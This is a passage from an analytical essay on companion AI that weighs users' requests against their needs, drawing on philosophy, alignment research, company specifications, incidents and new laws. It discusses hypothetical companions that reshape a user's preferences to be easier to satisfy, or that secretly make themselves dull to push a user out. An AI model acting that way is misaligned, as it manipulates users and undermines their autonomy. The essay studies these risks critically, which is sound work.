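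Some users also have no better option. One participant in the study by Vecchione and colleagues worked remotely, had very few contacts with the outside world and sometimes relied on Claude as a "pseudo friend". Vecchione and colleagues cite an average wait of 48 days for behavioural health services in the United States in 2025. Shi (2026), in *Relational Co-Adaptation in Emotionally Supportive AI*, which focuses on older adults, argues that companions are most valuable when other support feels out of reach, such as late at night. At such times, a suggestion to call a friend sounds hollow, because the person opened the app for lack of anyone to call.

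Shi nevertheless proposes that a companion might deliberately be unavailable at some hours, so that people have to look for support elsewhere. This might suit the man, who has colleagues and a sister. But it would remove the only help available to someone who is awake at three in the morning with nobody to call.

### Learning to want less

Shi also argues that we can't treat preferences as freely chosen when people formed them with few alternatives. Philosophers and economists call these *adaptive preferences*. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. For Elster, the problem is that the fox doesn't notice its preference changing, unlike someone who deliberately learns to live with less.

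The economist Amartya Sen used the idea to criticise the view that people are doing well if they have what they want. In a passage that Gabriel quotes, Sen observes that someone with few opportunities and little hope "may be more easily reconciled to deprivations" than someone more fortunate. Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in a desert area of southern India who had no reliable supply of clean water. Because they had never known anything else, they apparently felt no anger about their situation until a government programme gave them information about it.

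After two lonely winters, a man may tell his companion AI that he was never much of a people person. He may have learned something about himself, or he may have stopped wanting company because he couldn't get it. He would say the same thing in either case, so what he does once he has a real alternative would be better evidence. If a colleague he likes invites him to dinner and he would still rather stay in, the preference looks more like his own.

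A companion should still respect some preferences formed in hard circumstances. The philosopher Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that people can have good reasons to act on adaptive preferences that they would endorse on reflection. A housebound woman who has come to enjoy her evenings with an AI has made sensible use of what she has. If the AI refused to talk to her, she would lose that comfort and still be housebound.

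The best response to an adaptive preference is usually to widen a person's options. In Nussbaum's example, the women needed clean water and the knowledge that they could demand it, and overruling their choices would have given them neither. Mill could accept a companion mentioning a club with free lifts for new members, and the suggestion also responds to Nussbaum's concern. The two sides still differ on whether the companion should drop the subject for good once the man says he is content. Mill's respect for the man's judgement favours dropping it, while the evidence about adaptation is a reason to raise it again if his circumstances change.

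### Preferences that the companion changes

The companion may cause the adaptation. In the four-week trial conducted with OpenAI, people who had personal conversations with ChatGPT became more inclined to discuss personal issues with AI. If a month of use made the man content with less human contact, he would be doing well by his new standard but would have lost something by the standard he started with.

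Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give this problem a mathematical form. In the usual model, an AI system acts so as to collect as much reward as possible, and a single fixed *reward function* gives a score to each action in each situation. They let the reward function depend on the person's state of mind, θ, which the system's actions can change. The value of a plan π from the standpoint θ is:

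value of π by standard θ = expected sum over time of R_θ(situation, action, next situation)

Here R_θ is the score the person would give in state θ. If no single plan is best by every standard the person could come to have, the case is called *normatively ambiguous*, and mathematics alone can't determine which plan is best.

Suppose the man could have no companion, a companion that fills his evenings, or one that helps him meet people. Only the companion that fills his evenings changes his standard, and it does so after a month. The table shows what a month of each option is worth by his original standard and by the one he would adopt.

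| Plan | Monthly value, original standard | Monthly value, new standard |
|---|---|---|
| No companion | 0 | −3 |
| Fills his evenings | −2 | 5 |
| Helps him meet people | 3 | 1 |

Over ten months, the best plan depends on whose standard the developer uses.

| Rule | No companion | Fills his evenings | Helps him meet people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use his original standard throughout | 0 | −20 | 30 |
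| Use the standard he has each month | 0 | 43 | 30 |
| Use the standard he ends up with | 0 | 50 | 30 |

The second rule rewards the companion for changing the man into someone who is easier to satisfy, even though it seems respectful because it uses his own opinion at each moment. This incentive can grow when the companion plans further ahead. Over three months, helping him meet people scores 9 and filling his evenings scores 8, but over four months they score 12 and 13 respectively. A developer that switched from looking only at this week's engagement to planning for the longer term could therefore make the problem worse. Short-term planning isn't safe either, since Carroll and colleagues show that it can favour influence whose harms appear later, as with clickbait.

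The original standard gives a better answer here, but it can lock people into the preferences they started with. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when a therapy chatbot learns his preferences. The chatbot keeps encouraging those patterns, even though Charlie would otherwise have come to question them. If the man had first opened the app in the week he felt most bitter about his friend, he wouldn't want his preferences from that week to set the standard for the next ten years.

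They also propose a more cautious rule: a plan is acceptable only if it scores at least as high as the system doing nothing, by every standard the person could come to have. In the example, filling his evenings fails because it scores −20 by his original standard, while having no companion scores 0. Helping him meet people passes, scoring 30 against 0 by his original standard and 10 against −30 by the other. But if the contented version of the man found the suggestions so irritating that he rated each month at −4, that plan would fail too, and the only acceptable choice would be no companion.

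Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find that each either permits influence that seems wrong or is too cautious to be practical. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people help friends who are changing without a theory of it. They acknowledge that their model can't directly represent what a person thinks about the change itself. The man might dread becoming someone who is content alone, or he might welcome it, as a person entering a monastery might, so a developer could ask him before he starts.

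His answer wouldn't settle every case, because he may not foresee what the change will be like. But if the companion has made him content with less, his contentment isn't good evidence that it has served him. A developer should at least look for other evidence, such as whether he would still choose this life when he has people to spend his evenings with.

### Three ways to spend a winter

The other targets disagree even when nobody's standards change. Suppose the man also moved to the city to write a book about his grandfather's village. On informed reflection, he would put the book first and new friends second. His first winter could go in three ways:

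- *Long talks*: the companion talks until midnight and agrees with everything. He enjoys this more than he would enjoy the other two winters, and he sees almost nobody.
- *The book*: he chats for half an hour and then writes. The work is slow and rather lonely.
- *Evenings out*: the companion secretly makes itself dull after eight so that he will leave the house. He makes friends and abandons the book.

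| Target | Best winter | Worst winter |
|---|---|---|
| Request for more talk | Long talks | Evenings out |
| Revealed preference, if he always stays when the companion lets him | Long talks | Unclear, as he never chose between the other two |
| Reflective preference | The book | Long talks |
| Need for relatedness | Evenings out | Long talks |
| Need for autonomy | The book | Evenings out |
| Wellbeing, understood as pleasure | Long talks | The book |

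If wellbeing includes both friendship and achievement, the ranking depends on how much each counts.

The evenings out rank last on autonomy because the companion manipulated him into them. If it had openly suggested the club and he had decided to go, he could have made the same friends. Much of the conflict between meeting his needs and respecting his choices comes from how the companion acts, so a developer can reduce it without first deciding which winter is best.

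### Norms for a role

This is close to the proposal of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who think preferences are the wrong target for a general assistant because they change, conflict with each other and depend on the situation. Under their proposal, an assistant would follow the norms that suit its role, as a good human assistant does. It would still learn what each user likes, but would treat this as information about how to help.

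They suggest some of these norms. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person values. When a choice is hard, it helps the person understand the options without pretending to know which is better. It recognises that someone's values can matter more than their latest request, and it considers other people's interests. It would chat with the man, decline to condemn the friend after hearing only one side, and let the man choose between the book and the club.

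The proposal partly matches existing practice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that people who rate replies for developers often judge them against criteria such as helpfulness and harmlessness, rather than just reporting what they would enjoy. Some developers also publish rules for how their assistants should behave.

Deciding what role a companion should play is harder. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues note in *The Code That Binds Us* that one person may treat the same assistant as an adviser, a confidant and a coach at different times. A coach has to push the user sometimes, but the user would soon stop trusting a confidant who pushed every evening. Norms for human relationships also fit AI imperfectly. People are kept in line partly because others' anger or disappointment can hurt them, whereas an AI can affect a user's feelings without being hurt in return.

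Manzini and colleagues therefore ask only what would make a relationship with an assistant inappropriate. They use four values drawn from human relationships:

- *Benefit*: there is a case against any relationship whose burdens consistently outweigh its benefits.
- *Flourishing*: the relationship should leave room for the person to grow.
- *Autonomy*: nobody should exploit the person's attachment to influence their choices.
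- *Care*: since an assistant can't feel concern for anyone, the duty to pay attention to users' needs falls largely on its developers.

Manzini, Gabriel and colleagues (2024) explain in *Appropriate Relationships* that they set only a minimum standard because users can reasonably disagree about what a good relationship with an assistant would be. That minimum rules out a companion that secretly becomes dull after eight, and probably also one that flatters the man until midnight every night while his friendships lapse. It leaves him free to spend the winter on his book, or to talk about football for an hour because he likes it.

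Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in the norms to negotiate and agree on them, but these people want different things. Shi observes that users may value a companion for its comfort while their families would rather it encouraged human contact. The man's sister might like it to remind him to ring her every Sunday. That is understandable, but it doesn't give her authority over how he spends his evenings. The old friend has a stronger but narrower claim, because the companion's verdict could end the friendship and he has no chance to answer it.

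## How to infer a need and respond when it conflicts with the request

Even a companion with sensible norms has to judge from his messages whether the man in the new city is resting after a good day or avoiding everyone he might meet.

### What behaviour can't reveal

Suppose a companion could predict everything the man would do in any situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that it still couldn't work out what he wants from his behaviour alone. They divide a person into two parts. A *reward function*, R, gives each action in each situation a score for how much the person wants it. A *planner*, p, turns those scores into behaviour, and contains all the person's good sense, habits and mistakes. The behaviour that results is the *policy*, π:

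p(R) = π

An observer sees only a person's behavior, π, and any reward function R can produce that behavior when paired with some planner p. The table lists four explanations for why the man talks to his companion until midnight.

| What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| To talk until midnight | He always picks what he wants most |
| Nothing in particular | He would do the same whatever he wanted |
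| Anything except talking until midnight | He always picks what he wants least |
| Friends, sleep and a little comfort | He is fairly sensible but gives too much weight to the next hour |

Watching him for another year wouldn't help, because someone can extend each explanation to fit whatever he does.

Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Explanations like the first three are among the simplest by this measure, since each needs only a description of his behaviour and a few extra instructions. The fourth has to specify how strong his bias is and when it operates, which probably takes a longer program, though they argue for this without proving it. They prove that reversing both the wants and the planner always gives an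 explanation of about the same length, so simplicity can't distinguish what he wants from its opposite.

A system that acts without knowing what a person wants can make large errors. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result that, whatever plan such a system follows, the person could have wants for which that plan is at least half as bad as the worst possible plan.

### Assumptions that help, and what they cost

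People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions they didn't get from observation. A developer has to build some of these into a companion and has several to choose from.

The most common assumption is that people are *noisily rational*, meaning that they usually choose what they value more and make mistakes at random. In the standard version, the probability of a choice grows with the exponential of its value, as in the formula for reward models. If the man chooses another hour of talk over bed on nine evenings out of ten, the formula implies that he values the talk more by ln 9, or about 2.2 points. The assumption works well for random mistakes, such as occasionally opening the app by accident. But if he stays up out of habit, each further evening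 makes the companion more confident in the wrong conclusion that he values the talk more than sleep.

A developer could instead model a particular mistake, such as giving too little weight to tomorrow. Suppose the man acts as if an hour of talk were worth 6 and an hour of sleep 5. If he counts tomorrow's benefits at half their value, the sleep is really worth 10 and he should go to bed. If he counts them at nine-tenths, it is worth about 5.6 and he is right to stay up. So the answer depends on the strength of the bias, which the developer has to estimate and which can vary from one kind of choice to another. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a wrong model can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence.

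The developer could also ask other people which of the man's choices look like mistakes. These judgements differ between cultures and between people in the same culture. One person can also give different answers depending on the order of the questions. Sociable raters may judge an evening alone to be a mistake even though the man enjoyed it.

Finally, the companion could believe what the man says he wants. This also requires an assumption, because speaking is a kind of behaviour, and "I'm happy like this" is good evidence only if he knows his own mind and is being honest. The assumption is usually reasonable, and he can correct the companion if it misunderstands him. It is less reliable if his preference is adaptive.

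The proof concerns what behaviour can establish without assumptions, so it doesn't show how often sensible guesses are wrong. In practice, it means that a developer who trains a companion to look for needs has already made choices about what counts as a mistake. Users can dispute those choices only if the developer discloses them.

### What a warning sign is worth

With some assumptions in place, a developer can train a detector to look for signs of harm, such as long sessions late at night and no mention of other people. Even an accurate detector will be wrong about most of the people it flags if few users are being harmed. Suppose that using a companion harms 5% of its users, and that the detector catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. Among 10,000 users, the results would be:

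| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmed | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Not harmed | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,350 | 8,650 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,350 flagged users, 400 (about 30%) are being harmed, compared with 1.2% of unflagged users. The flag is therefore informative, but a companion that treated every flagged user as harmed would be wrong about 70% of them.

A second sign would help if it were independent of the first. The detector flags harmed users eight times as often as others, so a flag multiplies the odds of harm by eight, from 5:95 to 40:95. A second sign of the same quality would raise them to 320:95, a 77% probability. In practice, signs tend to occur together for innocent reasons. A nurse who works nights talks to the companion at three in the morning and may rarely mention friends because they are awake while the nurse sleeps.

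A detector's flags are less often correct when the harm is rarer. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential to distort a user's view of reality in about one in 1,300 conversations with Claude. If a detector with the same error rates looked for this, only about one flag in 165 would be correct.

These figures also depend on knowing which users were harmed. To measure the 80%, a developer has to decide whose evenings count as harmful, which requires the same normative assumptions.

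### Comply, ask or redirect

What a companion should do about a flag depends on the cost of each possible mistake. Suppose it can *comply* with a request, *ask* the user about it, or *redirect* the user to something else. Let P be the probability that the request works against the user's need. If it does and the companion complies, the loss is 10. If it doesn't and the companion redirects, the loss is 4, because the user came for something reasonable and didn't get it. Asking costs 1 in time and irritation, and for now we can assume that it always reveals the right response. The expected losses are:

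- comply: 10 × P
- redirect: 4 × (1 − P)
- ask: 1

The table applies this to users with no flags, one flag and two independent flags. For simplicity, it uses the chance that a user is being harmed as the chance that the request works against the user's need, although a person whose use is harmful overall can still make a harmless request.

| User | P | Comply | Redirect | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
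| No flag | 1.2% | 0.1 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| One flag | 30% | 3.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| Two independent flags | 77% | 7.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The companion should give most users what they ask for. With one flag, complying and redirecting are almost equally bad, and asking is much better. Asking remains the best choice for any P between 10% and 75%.

This advantage depends on users being able and willing to answer accurately. Suppose users with a harmless request always answer accurately, but some users whose request works against their need say that everything is fine, and the companion believes them. If everyone in the second group did this, asking would have an expected loss of 1 + 3 = 4.0 for a user with one flag, the highest of the three options. Asking has a lower expected loss than redirecting only if more than 40% of that group reveal the problem.

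People may not accurately tell a companion what they need because they are embarrassed, want to get the question out of the way, or don't know, as Herzog's listeners didn't always know why they followed a serial. A companion can make an accurate answer more likely by asking about facts, since "When did you last see a friend?" is easier to answer than "Is talking to me good for you?" It can also choose a better time to ask. A man who has just asked for another hour at midnight has a reason to say that he is fine, but he may no longer have that reason at breakfast.

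The losses are value judgements, and they vary between people. For someone with nobody else to talk to, the loss from being turned away might be 8 instead of 4, which would raise the expected loss from redirecting to 5.6 and make complying much better. If a user is about to attempt suicide, the loss from complying might be 1,000, so even a 1% chance of that gives complying an expected loss of 10, compared with about 4 for redirecting. Evidence that is far too weak to justify interfering with a late chat can therefore be enough to justify giving someone a crisis line number.

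### Replies to the man in the new city

The three responses to the man's requests for more talk and a verdict on his old friend might look like this:

- *Comply*: "I'm not going anywhere. And you're right, someone who just stops calling isn't worth keeping."
- *Ask*: "Happy to talk. Do you know why he stopped calling, though? Have you tried ringing him?"
- *Redirect*: "It's late, and I don't think another hour with me is what you need. Get some sleep, and ring him or your sister tomorrow."

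If the friend is ill, the first reply could help end a good friendship. If the friend borrowed money for years and turned nasty, the third reply sends the man back to someone he has sensibly decided to avoid. The second reply works in both cases, provided the man answers it.

A companion can also grant what is harmless and support his other ties at the same time:

- *Grant and support*: "Sure, let's talk. It hurts when someone goes quiet, especially when you've just left everyone behind. I can't tell whether he's worth keeping, because I don't know why he stopped calling. If you want to write to him, I can help. How was work?"

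With this reply, the companion talks with him about the situation without giving a verdict. It also says openly that it doesn't know, which matters because Cheng and colleagues found that people often read a neutral reply as quiet approval. The offer to help with a message has some experimental support, since people who used an AI to prepare for a difficult conversation were more likely to have it.

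Such a reply doesn't require a correct diagnosis or an answer from the user. Suppose it leads 40% of the people who need the suggestion to act on it, and irritates everyone enough to add a loss of 0.3. For a user with one flag, the expected loss is 0.3 × 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 = 2.1. That is better than complying or redirecting, though worse than asking a question that gets an accurate answer. The reply would stop working if the companion repeated the suggestion every night, because the irritation would add up and the user would learn to ignore it.

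### What developers tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published documents describing how their assistants should behave, and both cover this conflict. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude’s Constitution*, set out how Anthropic wants Claude to act, and the company uses the document in training. They list five things for Claude to attend to when it helps someone:

- *immediate desires*, meaning what the person is asking for, taken neither too literally nor too liberally;
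- *final goals*, the objectives behind the request;
- *background desiderata*, the unstated standards that a reply should meet;
- *autonomy*, the person's right to decide matters within their own life;
- *wellbeing*, including long-term flourishing as well as immediate interests.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude uses mostly programming examples to explain how to weigh a user's needs against their request. If Claude disagrees with the way a user wants to fix a bug, it can voice its concern but should then do it the user's way. If the user mentions that their boss will fire them unless the code works, Claude might consider whether to address their stress.

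Askell and colleagues accept reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and that is fine unless they have said they want to improve. When a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. This is close to the fourth reply above.

They also discourage Claude from assuming more than is reasonable about what a user "really" wants, and Claude should ask when a request is truly ambiguous. They don't require Claude to always recommend professional help when emotional topics come up, because a model trained to follow such a rule even when it doesn't help the person might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. Users can also ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help with personal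 struggles, as long as nothing indicates that they are at risk.

The list has no weights, so Claude has to decide how to balance autonomy against wellbeing in each conversation. Askell and colleagues prefer this to strict rules because judgement adapts better to unforeseen situations. They acknowledge that it also makes behaviour harder to predict and evaluate, and that Claude may not always behave as the document describes. A company that builds a product on Claude can restrict its behaviour further, for example by telling it not to discuss emotionally difficult topics. Claude would then redirect the man for business reasons, regardless of what he needed.

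OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. According to *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company intends to optimise replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This wording allows for long conversations that benefit users, but someone still has to decide which conversations do. The Model Spec is organised around a chain of command, which determines whose instructions apply when those of OpenAI, developers and users conflict. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section on respecting users' ties to other people, under which its models should avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance.

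According to the trade publication Search Engine Journal, OpenAI considers a user emotionally reliant if they show signs of an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to recognise when someone is treating it as a primary source of emotional support, and to respond by encouraging contact with real people and professional help. The company said that after an update to its default model on 3 October 2025, 65% to 80% fewer replies fell short of its standards. Those figures come from internal evaluations and reviews by clinicians, so they measure how well replies match OpenAI's standards, not whether users are better off.

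Both companies reject engagement as a goal, and both allow an assistant to comfort people. They differ mainly in emphasis. Anthropic describes continuing to support the person with concern for their other relationships, whereas OpenAI's reported training starts from recognising a particular kind of user, so it depends more on identifying those users correctly. If ChatGPT wrongly classifies the man as dependent on it, briefly mentioning his sister does little harm, but repeating a standard paragraph about professional help every evening could drive him to a companion app with fewer safeguards.

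### When a company overrides its users

A company can also override what users want by changing or withdrawing the product. This in effect redirects all users at once without asking them, including those the product was helping.

In February 2023, Replika's maker, Luka, removed erotic role-play from the app. Italy's data protection authority had just ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. Companions that had been users' sexual partners began to reject their sexual advances. Many users were distressed, and the moderators of a Reddit forum for Replika users posted links to suicide prevention services. In March, Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before 1 February.

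In a later study of the episode, Julian De Freitas and other researchers found that users felt their companion had lost its identity, and that this feeling predicted both mourning and a lower opinion of the new version. Some of the damage therefore came from the companion seeming to have become someone else, which could also affect users who cared little about the sex.

OpenAI made a similar change on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. After protests, it restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, though that is still a great many people given the size of ChatGPT's audience.

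Huiqian Lai analysed 1,482 social media posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. Some users had built their work around the model, and others were attached to it as a companion. Lai found that taking away their choice was a major reason individual complaints turned into collective protest.

This evidence shows that some people suffered, but not how many, because contented users have little reason to post. Their distress also doesn't show that the product was good for them, since people can miss things that harm them, such as cigarettes. It does suggest that withdrawing a companion hurts users, probably the most attached ones most. A developer who has decided that a feature is harmful can reduce this distress by giving notice and explaining the change, or by closing the feature to new users first.

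Regulation can have the same effect. Caixin's *China’s First AI Companion Rules to Curb Addiction, Protect Minors* (2026) reports that new rules prompted companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to disable persona features in their chatbots. Users who had done well with those personas also lost them.

### What the law requires

Several jurisdictions now have laws on companion AI, which differ most in how far they go beyond preventing suicide. California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) has applied since January 2026. It covers any system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, conclude that this definition probably includes some general-purpose chatbots.

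The California law requires little for adults. An operator must tell users that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users to crisis services. The operator must also suggest a break at least every three hours to users it knows are under 18. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

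A new California law will soon replace the state's rules for minors. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after getting tips from ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the law. The full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), limits children by default to one hour per session and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these limits. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop a companion from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, discouraging breaks, flattering the child excessively or simulating romantic interest.

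If an operator finds a credible and imminent threat that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm, it must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or connect the child directly to a crisis line. The text allows either, although Lecher describes alerting parents as compulsory. The operator shouldn't notify a parent if doing so would risk serious harm to the child, which matters when the child's problems come from home.

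Most of the new duties start on 1 July 2027, but the law removes the old rules for minors when it takes effect on 1 January. This seems to leave six months in which California requires no reminders to take a break.

New York's law, in force since November 2025, applies to users of all ages. Operators must remind them at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human, and must have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring people to crisis services.

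China's rules, which took effect on 15 July 2026, go much further for adults. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) provides the full text in Japanese translation. Providers must not pander to users in ways that induce emotional dependence and damage their real relationships, and they must not make replacing social contact a goal of the service. When a user asks to leave, the service must end the conversation promptly and not try to prolong it. That would rule out the tactics that De Freitas and colleagues found in their audit of goodbyes.

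| Law | Dependence | Breaks | Crisis response |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, adults | No specific duty | No specific duty | Refer users to crisis services |
| California, under 18, from July 2027 | Take measures against encouraging reliance for emotional support | One hour per session and two hours a day by default | Refer to crisis services; if a threat is imminent, notify a linked parent or connect the child to a crisis line |
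| New York | No specific duty | Reminder every three hours that the companion isn't human | Detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services |
| China | Ban on inducing dependence; pop-up reminder if a user shows signs of it | Reminder every two hours about time spent | Offer calming replies; if life is at risk, step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact |

Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) presents the two-hour reminder as a duty towards users who show signs of dependence, but in the full text of the rules it applies to anyone who uses the service continuously. The rules exclude work assistants and question-answering services that don't involve continuing emotional interaction, which may leave out some of the general assistants that many people use for company. Fines are at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000),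 which is small for a large company, but regulators can also order a provider to stop offering the service.

*价值嵌入与程序防御* (Xin, 2026) compares the draft of China's rules with the laws of New York and California. According to Xin, the American approach lets users decide what kind of relationship to have with an AI and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide, while the Chinese approach treats users as vulnerable and tries to protect their relationships with other people. Xin's description of the American approach still fits the rules for adults fairly well, but California's new rules for children are closer to the Chinese approach.

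The expected-loss calculation helps explain which of these duties are easiest to defend. A reminder after two or three hours barely inconveniences a contented user, so a law can require it for everyone without identifying who is dependent. China's pop-up for dependent users relies on detection, but a false alarm causes only a moment's annoyance. Time limits do more harm to users who don't need them, because a child happily writing a story with a companion loses the second hour just as a child who is avoiding everyone at school does. Some adults may be affected too, because California requires operators to determine each user's age or apply the children's protections to everybody.

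Contacting someone outside the conversation is the most serious step, because a mistake can't be undone. A risk to life may justify it even if many alarms are false. But people who know that a companion may call their family could stop telling it when they feel suicidal.

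## How to test whether a companion AI serves its users' needs

A companion could comply with all of these laws and still not help its users. Suppose the man in the new city asks to talk for another hour, and his companion infers that he needs company and offers to help him write to his old friend. A developer who says this served the man's needs is making three claims, and each requires its own evidence.

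| Claim | Evidence for it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| He lacked company, and this was harming him | An interview and a diary from before the companion acted | He already saw the people he wanted to see, or was doing well without them |
| The companion's conduct helped | A comparison with similar users whose companion simply kept talking | The other users do just as well |
| He accepts it in hindsight | His own judgement weeks later, when he knows what the companion did and why | He would still rather have had the hour of talk |

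The man might write to his friend, get a warm reply and feel much better. He had the need and is grateful, but if he was about to write anyway, the companion made no difference. Or the companion's suggestion might restore the friendship, but he might still resent the companion for bringing up the subject every night.

Developers can easily take the first claim for granted. If 60% of users lack company, a companion that attributes this need to everyone will be right about 60% of them without reading their messages. Researchers therefore need to assess users' needs independently and check whether the companion's inferences are right more often than that. They should also write down in advance which answers would count against a need, to avoid repeating Herzog's mistake of treating contentment and complaint as signs of the same thing.

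A companion AI can also fail the test of hindsight by granting a request that the user later regrets. Sharma and colleagues found users who sent messages Claude had drafted for them and later regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

### What the usual measures capture

The most common measure of loneliness is the UCLA Loneliness Scale. Its current version has 20 questions about how often people lack companionship, feel left out or have someone to turn to. Each answer scores from 1 to 4, for a total between 20 and 80. The questions don't use the word "lonely", which some people are embarrassed to apply to themselves.

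The man's score could fall without any additional human contact, for several reasons:

- He counts the companion as someone he can turn to.
- He fills in the questionnaire just after a pleasant conversation, and the feeling wears off by morning.
- He has come to want less company. Psychologists usually define loneliness as a gap between the relationships people want and those they have, so wanting less closes the gap as well as having more does.
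- The companion makes him feel understood, and this meets part of the need.

The last of these is a real benefit, but researchers can't distinguish it from the others using the total score. They can learn more by asking each question twice, once about people only and once about people and AI together. They can also ask how much company he would like, and send the questions at times unrelated to his conversations. If only the answers that include AI improve, he experiences the companion as company, but his relationships with people haven't changed.

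Other measures have different weaknesses.

| Measure | What it captures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Social network scales, such as the Lubben scale | How many relatives and friends a person hears from, confides in or could ask for help | They change slowly, and a cruel brother can count as much as a kind one |
| Scales of dependence on chatbots | Loss of control, distress when the chatbot is unavailable, reliance on it for comfort | A high score may describe someone who is content, or who has no alternative |
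| Momentary mood | How a person feels now, without relying on memory | Distraction can improve it while the need remains unmet |
| Records of contact with people | Calls, messages and time together, from diaries or phone logs | A log can't distinguish a quarrel from a good talk, and phone logs miss meetings in person |

Part of the problem with dependence scales is that dependence can mean different things. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, mention a questionnaire, LLM-D12, that separates relying on a chatbot for tasks from relying on it emotionally. They studied Character.AI and Replika conversations donated by 110 adults, and looked separately for signs of emotional overreliance and harm. Excluding role-play, 63.2% of the conversations contained at least one behaviour linked to overreliance, such as repeatedly seeking support or deferring to the AI's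 judgement. Only 10.5% contained observable harm.

A developer who counted every such behaviour as harm would therefore greatly overestimate the harm. But a transcript records only the harm that a user mentions, so 10.5% could be too low for these users. The behaviours appeared in only 9.8% of users' messages, so a test of one message and one reply will usually miss the pattern.

### What Replika users liked

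*Confiding in AI* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis, examines whether the conversations that users prefer also improve their wellbeing. It analyses 36,027 conversational turns from 52 people who used Replika in the 21-day trial by Guingrich and Graziano. It labels the conversations with 16 codes for the chatbot's behaviour and 28 for the user's, then relates these codes to participants' reports of their wellbeing and how much they liked the chatbot.

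How much users liked Replika did not correlate with their wellbeing. Those who liked it more tended to talk about it more like a friend and to praise it, but they also expressed more distress, criticised themselves more and returned to the same negative thoughts. Worsening self-esteem, social health and loneliness were associated with a largely different set of signs of distress. A developer therefore could not have relied on low ratings to find unhappy users.

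With 52 people, the estimate is imprecise. Even if the measured correlation were exactly zero, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.27 to 0.27, so a modest link in either direction would remain possible. Having 44 codes and several outcomes also makes it more likely that some correlations arise by chance. The signs of distress may reflect only that people who are getting worse write about it, whatever the chatbot replies.

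The original trial's data collection limits what the thesis can show. Guingrich and Graziano asked for permission to use the conversations only at the end, so that people would talk more naturally. This was sensible, but people who had confided the most painful things may have been more likely to refuse. They also paid participants weekly bonuses of $5 for using Replika on five days, $7 for six and $10 for seven, so how often participants opened it is weak evidence of how much they wanted to.

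The thesis also tests an evaluation based on OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI uses such evaluations to measure how consistently its models follow the Spec, and reports overall compliance of 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The thesis applies the method to 32 Replika replies, chosen from days when participants had disclosed a crisis. The evaluation reliably flagged bad replies to the crises themselves. It was inconsistent about replies to people who were distressed but not in immediate danger, and it almost never flagged sycophancy.

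Thirty-two difficult replies are too few to give reliable error rates, and Replika's makers never agreed to follow OpenAI's rules. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a good compliance score as evidence that users are doing well. If a companion agrees with the man about his friend every night for a month, each reply could look acceptable to a judge who sees only that reply.

### What benchmarks of companion behaviour score

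*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) is a benchmark, a standard set of test cases for comparing models. Its researchers developed it after studying 53 Reddit posts about AI companions. It has 368 messages like those users send to AI companions, and another AI model judges whether each reply reinforces companionship, maintains boundaries or does neither. All four models tested reinforced companionship more often than they maintained boundaries.

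INTIMA's labels depend on a theory of what is good for users, and even a helpful follow-up question can count as a tactic for retaining users. The original evaluation used one reply per message and one AI judge. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) reuses the categories with three judges and a majority vote. This makes the labels less dependent on any one judge, but it doesn't show that the labelled behaviour affects anyone.

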